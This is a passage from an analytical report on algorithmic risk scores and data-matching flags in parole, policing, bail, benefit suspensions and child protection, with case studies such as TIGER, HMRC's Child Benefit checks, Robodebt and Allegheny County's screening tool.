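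Nothing Alexander did in prison could have changed that. Most of the factors in TIGER are past facts, such as the offence, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations. Decades before, he had violated parole for a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. A score based on fixed facts may still predict well for a group. But a parole hearing is partly meant to find out whether someone has changed since his conviction, which this score cannot measure.

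Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record when he appeared before the board in 2021. The warden praised his efforts, and one board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was sober, worked as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. His success does not prove that the rating was wrong, because many people rated as moderate risk do not reoffend. Before 2024, the board could look for reasons to think that a particular prisoner with such a rating would not reoffend, as it did with Allen.

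Researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) and the state's corrections department developed TIGER to identify which prisoners most needed counselling, therapy and job training, using a federal grant of $1.75 million. A high score was supposed to bring a prisoner more help. The state began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018, and at first they often helped people get out. One man with a low score left prison after 44 years, according to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021).

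A tool's accuracy is different from a person's risk of reoffending. A tool that is right about 62% of people can still identify a group in which hardly anyone reoffends. Ed Shihadeh, one of TIGER's developers, described it as at least 80% accurate and dismissed the state's earlier tool, which was 62% accurate, as "about a coin flip". He seemed to confuse accuracy with risk when he added that it is useless to hear that every person has about a 50/50 chance of reoffending.

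Accuracy also depends on the base rate. LSU reports that 42% of parolees return to prison within five years, so a prediction that nobody would return would be right 58% of the time. If the 62% and 80% refer to the same outcome, the old tool was barely better than that and TIGER is clearly better. TIGER would still be wrong about one person in five, and the 80% figure does not show how many of those people it wrongly rates as moderate or high risk.

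Louisiana prisoners need a low risk score to get parole, but the score does not guarantee it. A digest by the state legislature lists the low-risk rating beside other conditions, including a clean disciplinary record, pre-release courses and, where it applies, addiction treatment. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although some of them would not be eligible for parole anyway.

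Paroles fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The score is only part of the reason, because the same law requires a unanimous board and a longer period of good conduct, and Governor Jeff Landry had appointed five of the board's seven members. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, or about 16 a month. Even if all those hearings would have ended in release, the cancellations would account for less than two thirds of the fall. This count excludes prisoners who never got a hearing date because of their score, so the score's share could be larger.

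The senator who wrote the bill defended it as a way to clear a backlog of hopeless applications, but the number of cases before the board had already dropped 40% between 2016 and 2023. The House passed the bill six days after the Senate, by 72 votes to 31, according to Plural Policy's *SB 5* (2024).

No official had a decision to make in Alexander's case, so automation bias cannot explain what happened. The legislature gave the score more weight than it deserves, and it also fixed a trade-off between harmful releases and needless refusals. If "moderate" began at a 40% chance of returning to prison, for example, then by the threshold formula, excluding everyone above that line would treat one harmful release as at least one and a half times as bad as one needless refusal. Legislators are entitled to make that choice, but they based it on categories that researchers had designed for allocating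 therapy.

### Arrests on a face match

Police can mistake a score for a fact before any judge is involved. A face recognition search compares a picture from a crime scene with a database and returns the most similar faces. The similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person.

The difference is large because the database is large. Suppose police search a million photographs with software that wrongly accepts one face in 100,000. The search will produce about ten wrong candidates. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, there will be about eleven candidates, each with on average a 9% chance of being him. If he is not in the database, all ten or so candidates are innocent.

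After facial recognition software proposes a candidate, a detective may compare the candidate's photograph with the original picture, or a witness may pick the candidate from a line-up. Either may find the likeness convincing, but this often adds less evidence than it seems to, because the software selected the candidate for that likeness. An innocent person who ranks first out of a million faces will nearly always look like the culprit. Independent evidence has to come from something other than appearance, such as phone records, fingerprints or proof of where the person was.

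Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent about five months in jail in 2025 after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition in a bank fraud investigation. According to local news reports, bank records eventually showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Those records already existed when police arrested her, so a simple check could have prevented the arrest.

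American immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street by their faces. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media in 2025 that officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, which an officer may put above a birth certificate. Officers who do this are treating a similarity score as stronger evidence than the document that establishes citizenship.

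404 Media has also reported on ELITE, a tool that shows immigration officers a map of possible targets with a confidence score for each person's address. Even if such a score were a well-calibrated probability, it would measure only how likely the person is to live at that address. An officer could not use it to predict who will open the door or to determine whether that person has a right to stay in the country.

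### How often judges depart from a score

Judges have more time than an officer on the street, and the law usually lets them disagree with a score. Field studies show that they often depart from the scores.

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson examined the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million cases. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail, but only 29% were. The law changed how judges set bail, but it increased releases only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

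This is compatible with Alex Albright's finding that lenient recommendations sway many borderline bail decisions, since judges may still reject such recommendations in cases they consider clear.

Letting judges depart from a score protects people from the tool's errors, but the departures can also be unfair. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

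Virginia introduced scores at sentencing, partly to keep the lowest-risk quarter of drug and property offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rates as high risk largely because of their age. This leniency was a mistake as crime prediction but is defensible as sentencing, since many judges consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same offence. If judges had followed the tool strictly, young defendants would have received longer sentences.

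The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which Kosuke Imai and colleagues showed a judge the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. Seeing it changed few decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of the same trial, found that the tool's recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Following the tool alone would have given worse results than leaving the decision to the judge.

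These studies are strong evidence against the claim that judges simply obey scores. They do not rule out over-reliance, which means following a score when it is wrong. A judge who rejects half of all recommendations can still follow the mistaken ones. In Kentucky and Virginia, the more visible problem was that the scores made little difference to releases or reoffending, so defendants faced the risk of errors for little benefit.

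The results also come from American judges who knew they were looking at a tool's output and had the authority to reject it. A Dutch judge who reads "medium risk" in a probation report sees an officer's conclusion, which matches the category from the OxRec tool nearly four times out of five. The judge may give it weight as an independent professional opinion even though it partly restates OxRec's percentage.

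## Stopping and reclaiming benefits

A benefit agency can stop someone's income before a judge or anyone else outside the agency has reviewed the case. The process starts with a signal that a claim may be wrong, such as a high risk score or a mismatch between two databases. The agency selects the claim for a check and asks the claimant for proof. If the proof is inadequate or the claimant does not reply, the agency ends the claim and may demand past payments back.

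Some agencies suspend a claimant's payment before asking for proof, and others ask first. A wrongly selected claimant loses some time if the agency asks first, but if it suspends first, she has no payment until she shows that the agency is mistaken. A false risk signal therefore does much more harm when the agency suspends first, even though the signal is equally accurate in both cases.

How an agency treats people who don't answer a letter also matters, because they may be ill or have moved house rather than emigrated. The researcher Kelle Howson told a webinar reported by Business Day that most cancellations of social grants in South Africa followed reviews that recipients had not completed. The reasons she gave included the cost of transport and notices that never arrived. If an agency ends a claim because the person didn't reply, and then counts it as an error found, the signal also looks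 more accurate than it is.

### The Child Benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the United Kingdom, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first payment and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it can go on paying people who have emigrated. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC tried to find these people with help from the Home Office, which compared claimants' details with airline passenger records and returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

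The Home Office advised that these records could not establish where someone lived. The records included people who had booked a flight and not taken it, and missed anyone who came home by ferry, train or across the Irish land border. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who lost her benefit over a flight she never boarded because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate.

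In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain. This check cleared 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants while it made enquiries, and found 61% of them ineligible.

The pilot had started from a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The travel records wrongly picked out 1,938 people, who were only about 1% of the eligible claimants in the sample but 46% of the matches. Their share of the matches was so high because few claimants emigrate. Before the wider rollout, HMRC was reassured by a figure similar to the 1%, an estimate that the eligible claimants affected would amount to less than 1% of all recipients.

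HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025 and dropped the payroll check from the start of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Operational and policy staff made this decision in a workshop, without a formal risk assessment. The travel data now covered five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. People who had travelled to European countries, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

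HMRC used data matching, not machine learning. A rule picked out people with a long gap between a recorded departure and a recorded return, and nobody saw a probability. Officials still made the same error as a judge who reads a high-risk flag as a finding about the defendant. A missing return flight makes emigration more likely, but HMRC treated it as proof that the person had emigrated.

According to HMRC, its staff decided on every suspension themselves. Automation bias may have contributed, but even a sceptical official would have struggled to spot a false match, because HMRC had removed the check most likely to contradict the travel record.

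The same rule also worked much worse in Northern Ireland, where many people fly home via Dublin. Of 826 claimants there, 82 (10%) were ineligible, compared with about 40% in the rest of the country.

### How many eligible families lost payments

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
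| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

These are the National Audit Office's counts as of April 2026. Its press notice, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives the number of eligible claimants suspended without warning as "over 8000". That figure is the 8,829 in the table and excludes the 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared, although in the rollout HMRC ran that check only after suspending them. The two groups total 14,156 people, or 59%. HMRC's chief executive gave an updated figure of about 14,400 for late July, after more appeals (Marks, 2026).

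Newspapers reported that about 17,000 people had their Child Benefit reinstated. That number came from HMRC, which told Parliament in January that 17,048 people, 71% of the total, had their payments back by the end of December (Civil Service World, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). HMRC later found that it had counted cases it had assessed but never opened (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise*, 2026). The corrected figure for the end of December is 12,800. The best available count is 14,400, so the press figure was too high and the audit office's headline figure is too low.

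Early reports also made the travel data look less accurate than they were, because eligible families tend to reply quickly. At the end of December, HMRC had found only about 1,000 people ineligible, which The Detail reported as 4.3% of those suspended. HMRC closed most of the remaining cases in January and February, and the ineligible count reached 9,600.

HMRC probably continued some people's benefit wrongly and ended other people's wrongly. After the problems emerged, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so a few emigrants may have kept their benefit. It also ended the claims of people who never replied, and neither Marks nor the audit office distinguishes them from people HMRC showed had emigrated.

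Appeals reversed around 14% of the findings of ineligibility in HMRC's child benefit pilot, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. In its first evaluation, HMRC counted 933 eligible people among the 3,656 in the pilot, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, but the audit office later counted 1,411.

### What suspending first achieved

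Keeping the payroll check at the start would have spared 5,327 families, about 38% of those whose payments HMRC wrongly suspended. The other 8,829 would still have lost payments, because HMRC suspended them before asking the families anything. Asking first would have spared everyone in both groups who could answer in time, so suspending payments before asking did more damage than leaving out the check.

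In an internal report quoted by The Detail, HMRC defended suspending benefits before checking whether claimants were still eligible. It said this protected public money and had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". The second reason amounts to using the loss of income to make people get in touch.

Child Benefit rates give a rough estimate of the money at stake in the first reason. In 2026–27, the benefit is £27.05 a week for one child and £17.90 for each further child. Paying 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would cost about £1.1 million if each had one child and £1.8 million if each had two. Waiting a month for replies would therefore have put at risk only about 2% or 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved, and HMRC could have tried to recover any overpayments. Paying until the end of every enquiry would have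 cost more, since many took several months, but HMRC could still have suspended payments to anyone who failed to reply within the first month.

The harm to families was much greater. James Willis, an engineer from Devon, lost the benefit for his two-year-old son after a short trip to Ireland for his sister's funeral. HMRC told him payments could take up to ten weeks to resume once it had his documents, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. HMRC did not confirm eligibility for about 1,600 of the 14,400 eligible claimants until after the end of December.

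HMRC apologised and backdated the payments. By April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. When the audit office asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to this low sum and to the low number of complaints. This is weak evidence of their experience, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation. HMRC could not work out how long families had waited on average.

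When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, staff began checking payroll records first. Claimants now have a month to reply before any suspension and another month before a decision, and they have to supply two kinds of evidence instead of four. The travel data now include ferries and trains, and HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland.

By late July, HMRC had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new enquiries and found nearly half of those claimants ineligible. The final share may be higher, since eligible people tend to be cleared first. The first rollout would have had a similar hit rate if it had started with a payroll check (9,010 out of 18,467, or 49%). The travel flag is still wrong about half the time, but an eligible claimant who replies in time no longer loses a payment. Self-employed people are still more likely to face a needless enquiry because the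 payroll check does not cover them.

### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the Targeted Case Review programme to check whether existing claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, are correct. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025, of which 243,600, or 21%, found an error, including underpayments. The share fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, as the programme grew.

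In 2026, DWP was testing a machine learning model to help choose claims for these reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, cites the 21% as a sign that many people go through intrusive reviews for nothing. This figure comes from reviews before the trial, so it is roughly the baseline the model has to beat rather than the model's own hit rate.

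The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) compares the claims DWP reviewed in 2024–25, 20% of which had errors, with a random sample, in which DWP found errors in 24%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the random sample counted errors as small as 10p and the reviews look for larger ones. Still, they don't show that the old way of selecting claims for review was much better than choosing them at random.

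A good model could therefore benefit claimants as well as the agency. In 2024–25, staff carried out 923,630 reviews to find 187,800 incorrect claims. If 40% of the claims they reviewed had been incorrect, they could have found as many in about 470,000 reviews and spared some 450,000 people a review. But claimants would benefit in this way only if DWP did fewer reviews. It wants the programme to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, so it has a strong reason to use a better model to find more errors instead.

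Since May 2022, DWP has used another model to check requests for advances, which are loans to cover the five weeks or so that new claimants usually wait for their first payment. The model refers risky requests to a caseworker. DWP found it about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. Most of its flags could still be wrong: if 2% of all requests were fraudulent, a model three times as good would be right about 6% of the requests it flagged. DWP reported in a letter to Parliament that over three years staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model, which directly saved less than £5 million.

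The National Audit Office also reports that the model refers too many claimants aged 45 or over and too many who are not UK nationals. DWP had enough data to test only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. It concluded that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate, but it did not have the data to know whether disabled claimants or any ethnic group fared worse.

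DWP used to pause claims while staff checked the cases that its software had flagged. Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs that it stopped doing so after "feedback from claimants and elected representatives", according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Like HMRC, DWP kept using the flags but changed what happened to people while they waited.

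Amsterdam's experience shows how hard it can be to correct a model that flags some groups too often. The city built Smart Check to identify social assistance applications that needed investigation. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an independent examination of its design and test results. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

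### Estimates that became debts

A risk model was one of several causes of the Dutch childcare benefits affair. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used the model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority sent the highest-scoring applications to an official, who checked them without knowing why they had scored high.

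The harshest consequences came when the authority reclaimed benefits. It often demanded back a family's entire benefit for the year, which could mean tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. In one case in 2014, it stopped payments to a group of parents because it suspected their childminding agency, and only then asked each family for proof. In 2017, the National Ombudsman condemned this treatment of 232 families. The suspicion did not come from the risk model, so a more accurate model would not have protected them.

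The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents and was still processing claims.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no model. From 2015 to 2019, it compared the income people reported to the benefit agency every two weeks with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the year.

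Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the software used their average over the whole year. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits only in the other half, when he earned nothing. His total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The software would therefore count A$13,000 as undeclared income from his time on benefits, although he had reported everything correctly.

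In early 2017, the agency defended its letters by saying that about 80% of them led to a debt, but it was counting debts that its own averaging had produced. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based only on averaged income was unlawful. A judge later found that it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million under a first settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

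In Michigan, the MiDAS system issued fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment benefit between 2013 and 2015. It spread wages over weeks in which people might not have worked. When it found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer came within about ten days, the system could record fraud without a human decision. The penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest.

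Michigan later reviewed 22,427 of the findings that the computer had made alone and found 93% of them wrong. Where staff had been involved, the error rate was still 44%. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay $20 million more to settle a lawsuit. A court approved the settlement in 2024.

The errors in both schemes affected people who could not easily disprove them. Someone asked about wages from several years ago may no longer have payslips, and the former employer may have closed. The agencies treated this lack of evidence as confirmation of their estimate.

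### When a low hit rate is defensible

The agencies have good reasons to look for incorrect claims. DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of what it spent on benefits, and £9.9 billion the year after, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Most fraud and error in Child Benefit comes from changes in circumstances that claimants have not reported. Finding these changes early can also help claimants, who will owe less than if the mistake had continued for years.

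A flag that only selects a file for review can be useful even if it is usually wrong. By the formula for thresholds, it makes sense to review a group of claims in which 20% contain an error if missing an incorrect claim is at least four times as bad as a needless review. If an official spends ten minutes comparing records the agency already holds, and the claimant never notices, missing an incorrect claim could reasonably be considered much more than four times as bad as a needless review.

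By the same formula, HMRC's suspensions, with a hit rate of 39%, would make sense if continuing to pay an ineligible claimant during the enquiry was more than about 1.6 times as bad as cutting off an eligible family. This ratio is lower than four to one, but the harms are different. The extra month's payment was typically between £100 and £200 and partly recoverable, while a family that depended on the money might miss a bill. Acting on the Child Benefit flag was therefore harder to justify than selecting claims for Universal Credit reviews, even though the flag was right nearly twice as often.

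Universal Credit reviews also burden claimants more than a ten-minute look at a file would. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. Their accounts raised serious doubts about whether the scheme can keep its procedures fair, though so few interviews cannot show how common the problems are. DWP could survey a random sample of people whose claims were reviewed and found correct, to measure how much time and income they lost to a needless review and how much anxiety it caused them.

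When a review finds an overpayment, DWP recovers the money and may impose a penalty or prosecute, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*. DWP's findings can be wrong. It has accepted that it wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid because its guidance was flawed, and it expects to take two years to identify them all, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. If a model is trained on records like these, it will flag more people in the same position for review, and those reviews will seem to confirm that the model was right.

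## Child protection investigations and removals

Most child protection models predict what an agency or a court will do to a family. Developers train them on old case files, which record every child a court removed from home but only the abuse that somebody discovered. The models also learn to repeat past mistakes. If courts used to remove children from families that only needed help with the heating bill, the next such family will get a high score, and the prediction will count as correct if a court removes that child too.

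### What a score of 20 predicts

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at Auckland University of Technology helped build several of the best-studied tools, including those in Allegheny County and in Douglas County, Colorado. These tools score a child from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will place the child outside the home within two years. The same score corresponds to different risks in different counties. A score of 20 meant a 35% chance of placement in Douglas County, according to Eiermann and colleagues, a 48% chance in the larger Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, and about a 55% chance in Allegheny County's test data.

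Even the 48% may be too high. If one child in twenty scored 20 and courts placed 48% of them, those placed children alone would make up 2.4% of all children in the trial, but courts removed only 2% during the trial. The shorter follow-up may explain this, or fewer children may have scored 20. Removals may also have become rarer since 2010 to 2014, the years the model's training data covers.

Developers choose placement as the outcome to predict because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's files. Defenders of this choice add that the score also tracks harm that hospitals record. The Child Welfare Monitor blog post *Using algorithms in child welfare* cites Allegheny figures in which the 5% of children with the highest scores had almost three times the injury rate of the lowest-scoring half. For suicide, the rates were 1 per 1,000 and 0.1 per 1,000. This is good evidence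 that the score reflects more than the agency's habits. But it would be wrong to read a high score as a forecast of suicide, because 999 in 1,000 of the highest-scoring children did not have that outcome.

Evaluations, like the models, can use agency actions and repeat reports as stand-ins for abuse. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted a decision to investigate in Allegheny County as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By these measures, an investigation that leads to a needless intervention counts as accurate, and so does dismissing a report about an abused child whom nobody reports again in that time.

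### Tracing a removal back to a score

In Allegheny County, the score is used only in the first of the decisions that can lead to a removal, which is whether to investigate a report. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse as the state defines it, so the score matters only for the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 of these other reports from 2010 to 2019. Screeners sent 44% for investigation, and about 9% of those investigations led to a removal within three months.

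A high score can cause a removal only if it changes the screener's decision and an investigator and a court, who don't see the score, then find grounds to act. Among reports that met the criterion for the county's high-risk label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, according to Fogliato and colleagues. If the tool caused the whole rise, 13 of every 71 investigations in this group, or 18%, happened because of it. If those extra investigations also end in removal as often as the others, about 18% of the children removed in this group would not have been investigated without the tool.

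None of the researchers cited in this section identifies a particular child who was removed because of a score. Doing so would be nearly impossible, because nobody can observe what the screener would have done without the score. Comparing groups can show that a tool changed how many children courts removed, but not which children it affected.

### Illinois and Los Angeles

In 2016 Illinois's child welfare agency signed a $366,000 no-bid contract for Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool that the Florida nonprofit Eckerd and the company MindShare Technology sold together. The tool gave each child a percentage chance, from 1 to 100, of death or serious injury. Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), an advocacy publication that draws on the Chicago Tribune's reporting, says that more than 4,100 children scored 90% or higher. The tool rated 369 children under nine at 100%.

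If those percentages had been calibrated, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered a serious injury. The agency could have caught the error by comparing that total with the deaths and injuries it recorded in a normal year. The tool also failed to give high scores to children whose deaths made the news. These misses are weaker evidence against it, since any tool will miss some cases and newspapers report the ones it misses. The agency's director, B.J. Walker, ended the programme in December 2017 because it was not reliably finding the cases that mattered most to the agency.

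Eckerd had promoted the tool by saying that no child receiving its in-home services in Hillsborough County, Florida, had died from abuse since the launch. Such deaths are rare, and there was no comparison group, so this is weak evidence that the tool worked. Project Milk Carton reports that a peer-reviewed statewide evaluation in 2022 found no evidence that the tool reduced severe maltreatment. By then, versions of it had reached at least eight other states.

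Los Angeles County developed Project AURA with the software firm SAS. In a pilot that ended in October 2014, AURA correctly identified 171 cases at the highest level of risk and produced 3,829 false alarms, so about 4% of its flags were correct (the PPV). The county concluded that so many false alarms would overwhelm its staff, and dropped the project.

A PPV of 4% can reflect good or poor prediction, depending on how common the outcome was. If 1 child in 1,000 had the outcome, the children AURA flagged were about 43 times as likely to have it as the average child, but if 1 in 50 did, they were only about twice as likely. Either way, staff would have had to look into about 23 families to find one of the 171. Los Angeles later built a different model, tried it in three offices and decided in 2024 to adopt it permanently, reporting that child safety had improved.

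Death and severe injury are rare, which is a practical reason to predict placements instead. Between a third and a half of the children with the highest scores are later placed. The drawback is that the agency partly controls whether a child is placed.

### What caseworkers do with a 12

In Douglas County, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. Eiermann and colleagues obtained transcripts of 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. For each report, a team reviewed the family's history, read the new report and discussed it, for about 12 minutes in all. Teams that the county had randomly assigned to use the tool looked at the score only after this discussion, an order that protects against anchoring.

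When the score agreed with their view, the teams said so and moved on. Middling scores frustrated them. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me," and another called such scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were placed, which would have shown them what a 12 meant, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20. Grimon and Mills report the same habit in the county they studied.

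When the score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually explained it away, sometimes with good reason. One team dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns behind the score. But several caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the tool did not use criminal records.

The score changed two decisions:

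- A team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse in which nobody could tell whether a child's cuts came from scratching. After seeing a 16, a caseworker urged the others to take the doubt seriously, and they reversed the decision.
- A team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a 20, a caseworker contacted the colleagues handling that case so that somebody would talk to the family.

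In both cases the score prompted the team to look harder at an allegation it had already read. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision. The caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful than usual, but the finding is still direct evidence against the idea that they simply follow the score.

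### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

The software fault that set some inputs to Allegheny County's tool to zero allows a better test of over-reliance. Fogliato and colleagues recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen between August 2016 and December 2017 and compared them with the scores the tool displayed.

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| High-risk label, all cases | 66% |
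| High-risk label that should not have appeared | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

If screeners had only followed what the screen showed, the first two rows would be equal, and so would the last two. Screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the very top scores, overstated risk made little difference to their decisions. Of the families mistakenly labelled high-risk, 57% were investigated, compared with about 45% of all families in the study. The label may have led to some of these investigations, but many of these families were probably close to the cut-off and might have been investigated anyway.

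Among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, investigators later opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had noticed real problems.

The recalculated scores, however, used records as they stood later, and an investigation can change a record, for example by identifying a different adult as the suspected abuser. Some scores may therefore look too low because the family was investigated, which would exaggerate the screeners' skill. Fogliato and colleagues consider such changes less important than the false zeros.

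The researchers suggest two reasons, besides access to the original records, why screeners caught mistakes. The screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and the tool didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have persuaded them to stop checking. Screeners hired since the tool was introduced have never worked without a score, so they may be worse at noticing a wrong one. The county could test this by giving experienced and new screeners the same past cases with some scores deliberately altered.

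### Fewer injuries in a Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records, which do not depend on a child protection agency's decisions. From November 2020 to March 2022, they randomly assigned households in a large Colorado county to two groups. The team deciding whether to investigate could look up the risk score for households in one group but not the other. The trial covered 4,681 children.

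There were about 13 hospital visits for injuries per 100 children with the score, compared with about 17 without it, a fall of 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%, so this result alone could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), which means that a difference at least this large would appear in nearly 5% of such trials if the tool had no effect. They chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the index.

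The evidence is encouraging but fairly fragile. In its favour, all six kinds of visit became less common. Also, for 11% of the children assigned to the tool, the score was temporarily unavailable, and their outcomes resembled those of the group without the tool. But the largest effect that Grimon and Mills report, a 60% fall in the share of children with extreme levels of harm, comes from an analysis they had not planned in advance.

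The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. About 30% of reports in the trial led to an investigation, and the tool did not change that rate. After studying notes of the teams' discussions, Grimon and Mills think the score saved caseworkers the effort of piecing together a family's past and left them more attention for the current allegation. For example, a team that sees a score of 18 knows that there is a long history and can discuss whether a parent's new partner has made things worse. If they are right, a rule that forced teams to investigate every high-scoring case could have lost the benefit. Grimon and Mills estimate that caseworkers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

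The trial cannot show whether the tool changed the number of removals. It had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change.

The results on race are even less certain, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children. With the score, the gap nearly disappeared, but some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly statistically significant reduction in the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a statistical command, and the corrected reduction is not significant.

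### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Allegheny County provides much more data on race, since about half of its reports involve a Black child. Before the county introduced the tool in August 2016, screeners sent reports about Black children for investigation 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that this gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterward. When they compared reports with similar characteristics and the same risk score, the gap narrowed from 6.4 points to 3.3.

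The gap narrowed most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where it fell by about two thirds. Most of these reports get the high-risk label, which makes investigation the default. This suggests that the default did more to reduce the gap than the score itself did, because it left screeners less room to treat similar families differently. Across all scores, the gap widened again in later years, but it stayed smaller for the highest scores.

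The gap in removals within three months also narrowed, by 1.7 points, or about half. This result is less certain than the one for investigations (it is significant only at the 10% level). To rule out other changes in the county as the cause, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared these reports with reports of abuse, which the county always investigates. The simple averages behind their estimate imply that the gap narrowed both because removals fell by about 1.4 points for reports involving Black children and because they rose by about 0.5 points for those involving only white children.

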